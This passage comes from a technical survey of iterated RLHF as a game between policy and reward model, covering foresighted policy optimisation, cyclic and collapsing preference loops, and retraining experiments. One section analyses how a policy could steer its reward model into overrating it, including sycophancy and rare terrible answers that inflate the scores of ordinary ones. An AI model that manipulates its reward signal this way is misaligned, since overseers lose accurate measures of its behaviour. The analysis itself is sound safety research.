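Without anticipation, the loop settles at the same stable point whichever side is slower. If the leading side anticipates the other, the loop reaches the best response whichever side leads, assuming that an anticipating overseer aims for utility minus cost, but the resulting reward models differ. When the policy leads, the reward model correctly predicts the utility of the policy's response, and the policy does not exploit the reward model. If the policy fully re-optimised against the reward model's slope of 0.643, it would jump to $y=1.61$.

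Both sides can even do better when the apparent follower leads. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and users shift their features by up to a distance $B$ to raise their predicted outcome without changing the true one. If $B$ is 2 and the true coefficients have length 1, the users gain 0.4 when the company leads, and the company's loss (above the unavoidable noise) is 0.4. When the users lead, they gain 0.5 and the company's loss falls to 0.25. Leading users shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the company rely on those features less.

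By this standard, the overseer is the slower side in the usual training schedule, since the reward model stays fixed while the policy takes many steps. The order that Gauthier and colleagues call natural requires the opposite, with a reward model that refits quickly and a policy that changes slowly.

### The steering term that ordinary training drops

Gauthier and colleagues work out what a leading policy would optimise. Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on the responses of a policy with parameters θ, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that minimises it. A leading policy would maximise its usual objective $J$ after that refit, $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the implicit differentiation from the overseer's hypergradient applies with the roles swapped:

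$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}\;\underbrace{-\,J_\phi\,L_{\phi\phi}^{-1}\,L_{\phi\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Algorithms such as PPO follow only the usual gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. They omit the steering term, which measures how changing the policy's responses would change the refitted reward model, and how that would change the policy's average score.

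In the one-parameter loop, the usual gradient is $w-\beta y$, and the refitted slope is $w=1-ky$. Adding one unit of detail lowers the slope by $k$, so the steering term is $-ky$. At the stable point, $y=1.11$, the usual gradient is zero and the steering term is −0.56. The fitted reward line is correct for the current response but overrates responses with slightly more detail. A leading policy would account for the drop in slope and reduce $y$ to 0.714, where the two terms cancel.

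Gauthier and colleagues also express the steering term as a bonus or penalty for each response. A leading policy behaves as if it were training on the reward

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\bar g\cdot I(y),\qquad I(y)=-L_{\phi\phi}^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y).$$

The influence function $I(y)$ gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters move if response $y$ gets slightly more weight in the data. The vector $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses, so it points in the direction of the parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. A response therefore gets a bonus if training on it moves the reward model in that direction.

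The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation with a small neural network, the loss had a direction of negative curvature at all 81 checkpoints they examined. In that case, the formula is a guide to the direction of the correction, not an exact derivative.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. To avoid inverting the Hessian, they replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score, which they write $\nabla_\phi r(y)$. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction becomes

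$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2.$$

Training lowers the reward for responses that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates. In the neural-network simulation, dropping the inverse Hessian changed the direction of the policy's update only slightly. The updates with and without it had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction.

This relaxed version has an obvious difficulty: it contains the true utility $U$. If the correction has weight $\alpha$, the policy's total reward is

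$$\big(1-\alpha\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2\big)\,r(y)+\alpha\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2\,U(y),$$

a blend of the reward model's score and the truth. In the linear simulation, α is 0.1 and the squared gradient at the target response is 12. The weights there are −0.2 on the score and 1.2 on the true utility, so the policy is mainly optimising the truth directly. The policy's success in reaching the neighbourhood of the target shows that the correction is pointed the right way, but a developer who could compute $U$ would have little need for a reward model.

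A second version, called lookahead, needs no access to the truth when choosing responses. It estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered a response's score, the reward model was probably overrating that response and will lower the score further. With squared error, the correction is the new score minus the old one. For pairwise comparisons, lookahead applies the same idea to the gap between two scores.

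The language-model experiment compared standard training with FPO, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of the 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight candidate responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, then trained to imitate one of them. Standard training picked the candidate with the highest score, while FPO added its correction to the scores before picking. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the chosen response and a reference response. Only the reward model's last layer was trainable.

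A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for human raters. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite false answers. The answers weren't labelled by policy.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
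| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% isn't a fair measure of the value of foresight. Standard training used the simulated rater on one comparison per prompt, while relaxed FPO used it on all eight candidates before choosing. The simulated rater also scored responses by their probability under the original Llama model. Since the policy started from that model, better access to the rater may have kept the policy closer to its starting point. The comparisons don't include the starting model, so they can't rule this out.

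Lookahead FPO had no such advantage, so its 54.6% is the more relevant number. The estimate behind it was fairly accurate, correctly identifying 93% of the time whether the reward model was overconfident about a candidate. But nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the 54.6% to 52.5%. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 reflects variation among questions. All runs used the same random seed, so the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

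The experiment was also small. Gradients were accumulated over four prompts, so each side made only about 125 updates, and the reward model never came close to refitting fully. The experiment therefore tests a low-compute correction in a short run where neither side best-responds, which is quite different from the game in the theorem. All three policies scored about 49% on a broad test of knowledge, so general ability didn't suffer.

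### When a leading policy would exploit the overseer

A policy that accounts for future changes to the reward model might act to bring about changes that favour it. Zrnic and colleagues cite research showing that ride-share drivers have done this to a pricing algorithm. The drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and then return. They can lead because the algorithm reacts quickly to supply.

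Gauthier and colleagues describe a leading policy as self-correcting because it discounts responses that the reward model overrates. But they also note that a response earns a bonus if it causes the reward model to overrate it, and they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimates. Which effect occurs depends on how the overseer fits the reward model and whether the labels are right.

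A leading policy cannot exploit the reward model if the overseer fits the model fully to the policy's latest responses by squared error, with accurate labels, no penalty on the parameters and a free intercept (a constant that can shift all scores). The best intercept makes the average error zero, so the policy's average score after refitting equals its average true utility, even if the reward model is badly wrong about individual responses. The policy would therefore maximise true utility minus the KL penalty. This is our own calculation, and it explains why steering helps in the simple examples.

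Without the intercept, the guarantee fails. For example, if the one-parameter reward model is $r(y)=wy$ with $k=0.5$, and the policy always gives $y=1$, the fitted slope is 0.5, and both the score and the true utility are 0.5. Suppose the policy then starts giving a terrible answer, $y=-5$, once in every 50 responses. That answer's true utility is −17.5, but the reward model predicts only −2.5. To reduce this error, the overseer raises the slope to 1.51, which also roughly triples the score of every ordinary answer. The policy's average score rises to 1.33 while its average utility falls to 0.14.

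The exact steering term encourages this. It gives the terrible answer a bonus, even though the reward model overrates it, because correcting the error raises the scores of the other answers. FPO's approximation is safer here than the exact formula. It includes only the effect on a response's own score, so it would penalise the terrible answer.

Reward models trained on comparisons have a related weakness, because the labels don't determine each prompt's offset. The offset matters to a leading policy if the policy's behaviour affects the offset. Suppose the overseer learns the true gaps perfectly and then shifts the scores so that the policy's latest responses average zero. A leading policy would expect an average score of zero after refitting, whatever it did. It would have only the KL penalty left to optimise, so it would stay at the reference policy. Setting the average to zero on the reference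 policy's responses instead would remove the problem.

Mistaken raters are harder to deal with, because the steering term measures error against their labels. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 0.2, the reward model scores it at 0.5, and raters would score it at 0.8. The reward model is already too generous, but its score is lower than the raters' would be, so foresight adds a bonus. Ordinary training would also teach the policy to flatter once the overseer had collected those labels, but a foresighted policy would learn this sooner.

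Ordinary policy gradients don't reward such steering, but selection among whole training runs could, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If a developer keeps the policy that scores highest on its own refitted reward model, policies that happen to have inflated their reward models' scores will tend to be selected. Swapping reward models between runs before scoring would remove that advantage, but not any advantage from errors that all the raters share.

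## Preferences that make the loop cycle or collapse

If a reward model can represent the labellers' preferences exactly and has enough labels, refitting settles in one round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated training under more general preferences and let the reference policy change from round to round. They find that the policy can cycle forever if the preferences are circular, for example if labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Even when labellers agree on a ranking, the policy can settle on giving almost nothing but the top response.

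Their main analysis uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But the policy still determines which responses labellers compare, as in the loop described so far. A fitted Bradley-Terry reward model also ranks responses in the same order as IPO, as explained below. Both failures therefore also occur in loops with a reward model, though they start at different values of β.

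### An update with three controls

IPO scores a response by its win rate, the probability that a labeller prefers it to a response drawn from some sampling distribution $\mu$:

$$W_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's designers chose this objective partly because the best policy for a fitted reward may not be a good one by the preference probabilities themselves. The optimal policy has the same closed form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward model's score. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL strength. We'll call it $b$, so $b=1/\beta$ and a larger $b$ means a stronger update. One round of their loop is then

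$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,b\,W_{\mu_t}(y)},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

Besides $b$, the developer controls α and λ, which both lie between 0 and 1. The parameter α sets how far the reference follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. The parameter λ is the share of responses sampled from the current policy (on-policy samples). The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an older model.

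### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose there are three responses, and labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. With $a=0.3$, the preferred response in each pair wins 80% of the time. Let the reference be uniform, with α = 0 and λ = 1. A policy that gives all three responses equally often stays where it is, because every response then wins half its comparisons. If the policy gives A slightly more often, C's win rate rises, so the next policy gives more C. That raises B's win rate, and the resulting increase in B then raises A's.

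Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies a small deviation from the uniform policy by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}}.$$

In this example the uniform policy is unstable once $b$ exceeds $\sqrt3/a$, or about 5.8. They also prove that the loop converges from every starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\|P-\tfrac12\|<1.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of preference probabilities, with ½ subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. It equals $\sqrt3\,a$ here, so the proof covers values of $b$ below about 3.85. For $b$ between 3.85 and 5.8, only local stability follows, meaning that the policy returns to uniform if it starts close enough. The proof does not cover more distant starts in this range.

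The table follows three values of $b$ from the same start. Each cell gives the percentages of A, B and C.

| Round | $b=3$ | $b=5$ | $b=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 1 | 33, 26, 41 | 32, 22, 46 | 30, 16, 54 |
| 2 | 29, 36, 35 | 22, 40, 37 | 11, 50, 39 |
| 3 | 33, 35, 31 | 34, 41, 25 | 36, 53, 11 |
| 4 | 35, 33, 33 | 42, 29, 30 | 69, 14, 17 |
| 5 | 33, 33, 34 | 33, 27, 40 | 18, 6, 76 |
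| 6 | 33, 34, 33 | 27, 37, 36 | 3, 72, 25 |

At $b=5$ the loop also converges from this start, but the deviation shrinks by only about 13% a round. At $b=8$ the swings grow until the policy mostly gives a single response in any given round, and by round 10 it gives B 79% of the time.

A developer could easily mistake this for progress, because each new policy in the last column beats the one before it. This happens because the update always moves towards responses that beat the current policy. Labellers prefer round 5's policy to round 4's 62% of the time, and round 6's to round 5's 63% of the time, but they prefer round 6's to round 4's only 43% of the time.

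Mixing in samples from a fixed source damps the cycle. With λ = 0.5, the threshold doubles to about 11.5. A moving reference lowers the threshold to about 2.5 at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the uniform policy is unstable for any positive $b$.

However, a moving reference can help if the developer also reduces $b$. The resting point depends only on $b/(1-\alpha)$, so α = 0.5 with $b=4$ has the same resting point as α = 0 with $b=8$. Each round now multiplies a small deviation by 0.85 instead of 1.39, so the loop settles. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use small steps of this kind in an algorithm called Nash-MD. Their target is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each tries to win comparisons against the other and pays a KL penalty. In each round, Nash-MD compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the fixed reference, and the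 steps shrink over time. They prove that after $T$ rounds the latest policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

At β = 0.125 ($b=8$), the bound reaches 0.01 after about 51,000 rounds. The result applies to the latest policy, not just to an average over all rounds.

### Why a reward model can't represent a cycle

A reward model gives each response a single number. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C, so no set of scores can represent labellers who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes this point for a very general class of reward models, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another doesn't solve the problem.

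The Bradley-Terry model also rules out some preferences that don't run in a circle. The log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. In the example, each is 1.39, so they sum to 4.16. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can match the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds around every such circuit sum to zero. For instance, if 80% of labellers prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, scores can match these preferences exactly only if 94% prefer A to C.

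A group of labellers can have circular preferences even if each labeller's ranking is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks C above A above B, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks A above B above C. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Something similar may happen when a language model supplies the labels. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's circular preferences can come from averaging over several coherent rankings.

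When no scores fit all the preferences, the best fit depends on which responses labellers see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry loss weights the error on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each response's overall win rate against the sampling policy, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the reward model ranks responses by their win rate against the current policy, as IPO does.

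Suppose the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, as at the start of the table. The best-fitting reward model then scores C at 0.31, A at 0 and B at −0.31. It predicts that 65% of labellers prefer C to B, when 80% prefer B. If the policy gave B half the time instead, the best fit would put A first and C last. More labels or a larger network would change neither result.

Chen and colleagues prove for DPO that this sensitivity disappears only when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry form exactly. DPO's exact solution is the policy one would get by fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model and then fully re-optimising against it, so their results also describe the idealised reward-model loop. Near the uniform policy, a small difference in win rates becomes a score gap four times as large, so cycling starts at a value of $b$ one quarter as large. With $a=0.3$, α = 0 and λ = 1,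 the threshold is 1.44, so the loop fails to settle at the uniform policy if β is below about 0.69. For the three people above, $a$ is 1/6 and the limit is about 0.38. A developer using β = 0.1 would be well below both limits.

A model that takes two responses and predicts which one wins can represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Munos and colleagues argue that such a preference model also suits repeated training, because developers can keep it and add new data, whereas a reward model has to be relearned as the policy changes. Using a preference model corrects the predictions but doesn't stop the policy from cycling. The policies in the table trained on the exact preference probabilities, and the one at $b=8$ still never settled.

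### Convergence on a single response

The second failure can happen without circular preferences. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property.

Take two responses, where 80% of labellers prefer A to B, and a uniform initial reference. A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.3 whatever the sampling distribution, so each round changes the log-odds of A against B from $L$ to $\alpha L+0.3b$. They settle at

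$$L=\frac{0.3\,b}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $b=5$ and a fixed reference, the policy gives A 82% of the time, close to the share of labellers who prefer it. At α = 0.5, it gives A 95% of the time. At α = 0.9, it gives B about once in three million responses. At α = 1, the log-odds of A grow by 1.5 every round without limit, the same compounding as when each policy became the next reference.

Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of responses, with a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. At α = 1, the top response's probability goes to 1 and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, goes to zero. For α below 1, the top response's probability eventually stays above

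$$1-\frac{1}{e^{x}-1},\qquad x=\frac{b\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here δ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking in their win rates against the fixed source $\pi_0$. The bound is loose, guaranteeing only 82% for the two-response example with $b=5$, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5.

They conclude that a more diverse reference or fixed source of samples can't fundamentally prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds. That is right at α = 1 but too strong for smaller values. At the resting point, the original reference's log-odds still count in full, while the moving reference multiplies the effect of the preferences by $1/(1-\alpha)$. But at α = 0.9, the original reference would have to favour B by a factor of about three million to keep the two responses equally likely.

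A developer who checks only whether training has settled would find nothing wrong. The policy stops changing and the reward model can be perfectly accurate, even though one labeller in five prefers a response the policy never gives. Labellers may also have preferred A for a bad reason. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* notes that a habitual preference for familiar formats or short answers can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while reversing the choices people would make on reflection. The loop would amplify such a habit as readily as a considered preference.

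On-policy sampling can add to the concentration under IPO. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and both beat each of 98 poor responses 99% of the time. If labellers compare responses drawn evenly from all 100, A's win rate is only 0.004 higher than B's, because nearly every comparison involves a poor response that both would beat. If they see only A and B, equally often, the gap is 0.2. At $b=10$ and with a uniform reference, this raises A's share of the responses that are either A or B from 51% to 88%. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for Bradley-Terry preferences with a few good responses and many poor ones. On-policy sampling doesn't have this effect with a reward model that fits Bradley-Terry preferences exactly.

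On-policy samples can also improve the ranking. If A beats every other response 51% of the time and B beats everything except A 99% of the time, IPO ranks B first when most samples are poor. Once the policy mostly gives B, A moves ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that when one response beats all others, no fixed sampling distribution always ranks it first, but sampling it often enough does. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, argue that the best data mix changes during training, with diverse data helping early on and high-quality data helping later. They tested this on five language models with DPO and one other method.

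### Simulations on HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took the 7,497 prompts with at least four responses and picked four responses for each. For every pair of responses, they chose one of the five attributes at random and computed a preference probability by applying the logistic function to the difference in ratings. This produced 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. They dropped the remaining 2,455.

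They then ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on each set, starting from a uniform policy and varying α and the product $b\lambda$. On the cyclic sets, the policy's average variation over time grew as either quantity increased. This variation differed widely between sets, which is consistent with the theory because the threshold depends on the preferences. On the transitive sets, raising either quantity pushed the policy's final entropy close to zero.

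Varying $b$ and λ separately gave less consistent results. More on-policy sampling strengthened the cycles, but it slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive sets. This goes against Chen and colleagues' general warning that on-policy sampling pushes the policy towards collapse. With only four responses per prompt, there is no long tail of poor responses like the one in the example above. In the DPO version, $b$ and λ again had a strong effect on the cycles, while α had little. Cycling and collapse also both appeared when Chen and colleagues replaced each preference probability with the average of five simulated votes.

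These experiments apply the update formula to four-response tables and don't train a language model, so they test whether the theory holds across different preference patterns, but not its assumptions about training. The cycles also depend on how Chen and colleagues built the preferences. Ratings on any single attribute always give a consistent ranking, so a cycle can appear only because different pairs are compared on different attributes. The attributes do conflict, but a group of labellers who each chose their own attribute would average over those conflicts and would probably produce fewer cycles.

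*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles in a similar way from another dataset, UltraFeedback, by choosing three responses that each beat another on a different attribute. It shows that preference models with more than one score can learn such cycles. Neither dataset shows how often actual labellers' preferences are cyclic, so we can't infer how often a reward-model loop would cycle for this reason.

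## What repeated retraining has done in experiments

In the experiments below, repeated retraining usually made the reward model harder to exploit. Keeping old labels, using a larger reward model and restarting the policy each round all helped. Most of the language-model experiments ran for five rounds or fewer and tracked the quality of the policy's responses, so they are good evidence about whether retraining helps but weak evidence about whether the loop converges.

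### Early results

Researchers noticed early on that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained policies on video games and simulated robot tasks, using comparisons between short clips of behaviour. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the policy sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

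Bai and colleagues applied regular updates to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), refreshing the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human labels. Wolf and colleagues explain that the updates were meant to correct the reward models' unreliability at high scores.

In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when the reward model stays fixed. It replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model so that a smaller reward model's scores could be compared with the gold scores throughout training. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Most later experiments on repeated retraining also use a gold model as the labeller.

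### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues used this set-up to test the main choices a developer faces when repeating RLHF. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for research on RLHF, and the gold model chose between them. A new reward model learned from these labels, starting from the same checkpoint every time. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps against the new reward model. The experiment ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four.

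In the best configuration, the reward model trained on all comparisons collected so far, and the policy restarted each round from its supervised checkpoint, which was fine-tuned only on example answers. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergences.

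Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most in optimisation. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. This comparison can also miss errors, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different responses.

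**Combining labels.** Pooling all the comparisons, which gave 4,000 by the fourth round, worked clearly better than training on only the newest 1,000 or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all the rounds so far. The advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Most of the benefit probably came from having more data, because the mixed sample, which should damp swings between rounds without adding data, did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

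**Combining reward models.** An overseer can also keep the old reward models and merge them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their parameters, and taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter models, neither kind of averaging clearly improved on using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for mixtures doesn't cover merged reward models, so these results don't test it.

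**Restarting or continuing the policy.** Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses also became less varied, which leaves an optimiser fewer alternatives to build on. Gold scores improved every time when the policy was restarted each round with the same kind of mixed sample.

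A compromise is to start each round partway between the last round's starting weights and its final weights. Average scores then improved steadily, and the larger reward model made this option more competitive, but runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover. A full restart can undo a bad round because only the labels carry over. The next reward model still learns from the bad responses, while the policy goes back to a version that rarely gives them. However, the policy has to relearn the same things each round, which limits how much it can improve in 6,000 steps.

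In theory, the policy's starting point would make no difference if the policy fully re-optimised every round with the same reference policy throughout. It mattered here partly because training stopped well before full re-optimisation. The policy stayed near its starting point mostly because the number of steps was limited. The KL penalty had little effect. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the score by only 0.02 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.02 means that labellers prefer the better response 50.5% of the time.

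### What four rounds can show about convergence

For most methods, the gains became small after the third round. A converging loop would look like this, but so would several others.

Pooling flattens the curve by itself. In the fourth round only a quarter of the training data is new, so the reward model changes less than it would if the overseer refitted it to fresh labels alone. In the one-parameter loop at β = 0.4, refitting to the latest response alone diverged, but with pooling the responses looked fairly settled by the fourth round. A flat curve with pooled data is therefore weak evidence about how the same loop would behave without pooling. The limit on training steps could also produce a plateau, since a policy that restarts every round can improve only a limited amount in those steps, however good the reward model is.

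Wolf and colleagues compared each reward model with the gold model, not with the next reward model. To test convergence directly, one could score a fixed set of responses with successive reward models and measure how much the scores change. Some change is inevitable because each round's labels are a random sample, so a natural baseline is the difference between two reward models trained on separate samples from the same policy. If successive rounds differ by no more than that, the loop has settled to within sampling noise.

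Four rounds are enough to reveal a fast failure, such as the one in the continued policies, but they can miss slower changes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran five rounds with pooled labels and restarts, starting from a policy they had trained to use an irrelevant keyword in its better answers. Labels that favoured quality therefore favoured the keyword too. The keyword spread in the second and third rounds much as it had in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth, though the quality of the answers also improved less. The first three rounds alone would have suggested that retraining had no effect on the problem. By the fifth round, most of the new comparisons had the keyword in both answers, so their labels no longer favoured it.

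Experiments that use a gold model as the labeller can't show the cycling that Chen and colleagues predict for circular preferences, however many rounds they include. The gold model gives each response a single score, so its preferences can't be circular.

### Capacity and memory over 4,000 iterations

Gauthier and colleagues ran ordinary retraining for much longer in their simulation with a single sharp peak of utility in ten dimensions, using 4,000 iterations for each of five random seeds. In every iteration, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trained on a buffer of 50 recent responses, five of them new. Neither the policy nor the reward model fully re-optimised, so each iteration was a small update rather than a complete round of retraining.

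They first varied the size of the reward model. A network with two layers of 32 units (about 1,400 parameters) left the policy far from the peak, but the failure largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units (about 69,000 parameters). The language-model results fit this pattern, since Wolf and colleagues' 160-million-parameter reward models consistently did better than their 70-million-parameter ones.

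Gauthier and colleagues then went back to the small network and varied how many old responses it could train on. Increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 did not consistently prevent the failure, but keeping every response brought the policy close to the peak.

The small network's failure with a short buffer looks more like a problem of coverage. Limited capacity alone can't explain it, because the network did well with the full history and so must have been able to represent utility well enough to guide the policy.

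A buffer of 500 responses holds only the last 100 iterations. The standard deviation of the policy's random variation also shrank during the run, from 0.1 to 0.001 in each dimension, whereas utility halves only at a distance of about 1.9 from the peak. Late in training, 500 recent responses were nearly identical and gave little more information about the peak's location than 50 did. The full history also included responses from the many different places the policy passed through early in the run.

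The larger network succeeded with a buffer of only 50 responses. Perhaps training it on new responses did less damage to what it had learned about others, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't test this. They changed one factor at a time, so we also don't know whether a large network would succeed with a buffer of one response.

Keeping old data can't make up for a reward model that cannot represent utility. In the one-parameter loop, averaging over all rounds stopped the swings, but the policy still settled on too much detail. Old data help most when the reward model is flexible enough to fit them all.

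### Reweighting old labels

Since fresh labels are expensive, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a way to update the reward model without them. They reuse the original comparisons but give each one an importance weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the supervised policy that generated the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as the supervised policy to give each of the two responses, the comparison counts nine times as much. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on fresh ones.

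The correction is useful only when the reward model can't represent the true preferences. If it can, then with enough labels the best fit is the same for every policy. Ackermann and colleagues assume it can't, and show that a reward model fitted to the first policy's responses is then generally not the best one for later policies, even with unlimited labels.

They also prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit for the current policy as the number of labels grows. Their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so the number of labels needed for a given error grows with the square of that weight. For a KL-penalised policy with scores between 0 and 1, the weight can reach $e^{2/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 this is about 485 million, which is too large for the guarantee to have practical value.

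For their language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore shrink the weights. They replace the denominator with a mixture that keeps the ratio below 10, then raise that ratio to the power of 0.001. By our calculation, this removes almost all of the correction. No comparison can gain more than 0.23% in weight, and one that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce still keeps 98.6% of its weight.

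The method still worked well overall. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, with a policy of 1 billion parameters and a gold model of 8 billion. Averaged over three seeds, the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% after two. The version with one retraining also used a third fewer training samples than ordinary PPO.

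Further runs, each with a single seed, help to show where the gain came from.

| Training method | Win rate against the reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |
| Reward model retrained three times | 74.4% |
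| Reward model retrained four times | 74.9% |

The full method also moves the reference policy at each stage. Doing this without changing the reward model (third row) accounts for most of the gain from the first retraining. A moving reference acts like a smaller β, but Ackermann and colleagues couldn't match the full method by lowering β in ordinary PPO.

The later gains may come from the retraining itself. A new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old one's errors loses some of its advantage. The reported comparisons don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they can't show how much the reweighting adds. The one experiment with full weights used a two-dimensional toy problem and a reward model with four hidden units. Three stages brought the policy close to the optimum in that experiment, while ordinary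 PPO stalled.

The fourth retraining added only half a point to the win rate, which Ackermann and colleagues say seems to level off. The standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was about two to three points, so a single run can't confirm this. The policy could also keep changing while the win rate holds steady, because with a moving reference each stage concentrates the policy further even if the reward model stays the same. In tests on a chatbot task with another model, variety fell slightly, from an average of 11.9 distinct meanings among 20 answers to the same prompt after ordinary PPO to 11.3 after two retrainings.

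### How often to update, and how strong a penalty

Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they updated the reward model after every 100,000 training samples than after every 50,000 or 25,000. They recommend training the policy until it converges on the current reward model, which is close to the full re-optimisation in the Stackelberg game. Longer training between updates may have helped for a reason specific to PPO, which relies on a value network to predict rewards. The researchers reset this network at every update, and its predictions are poor until it has trained for a while.

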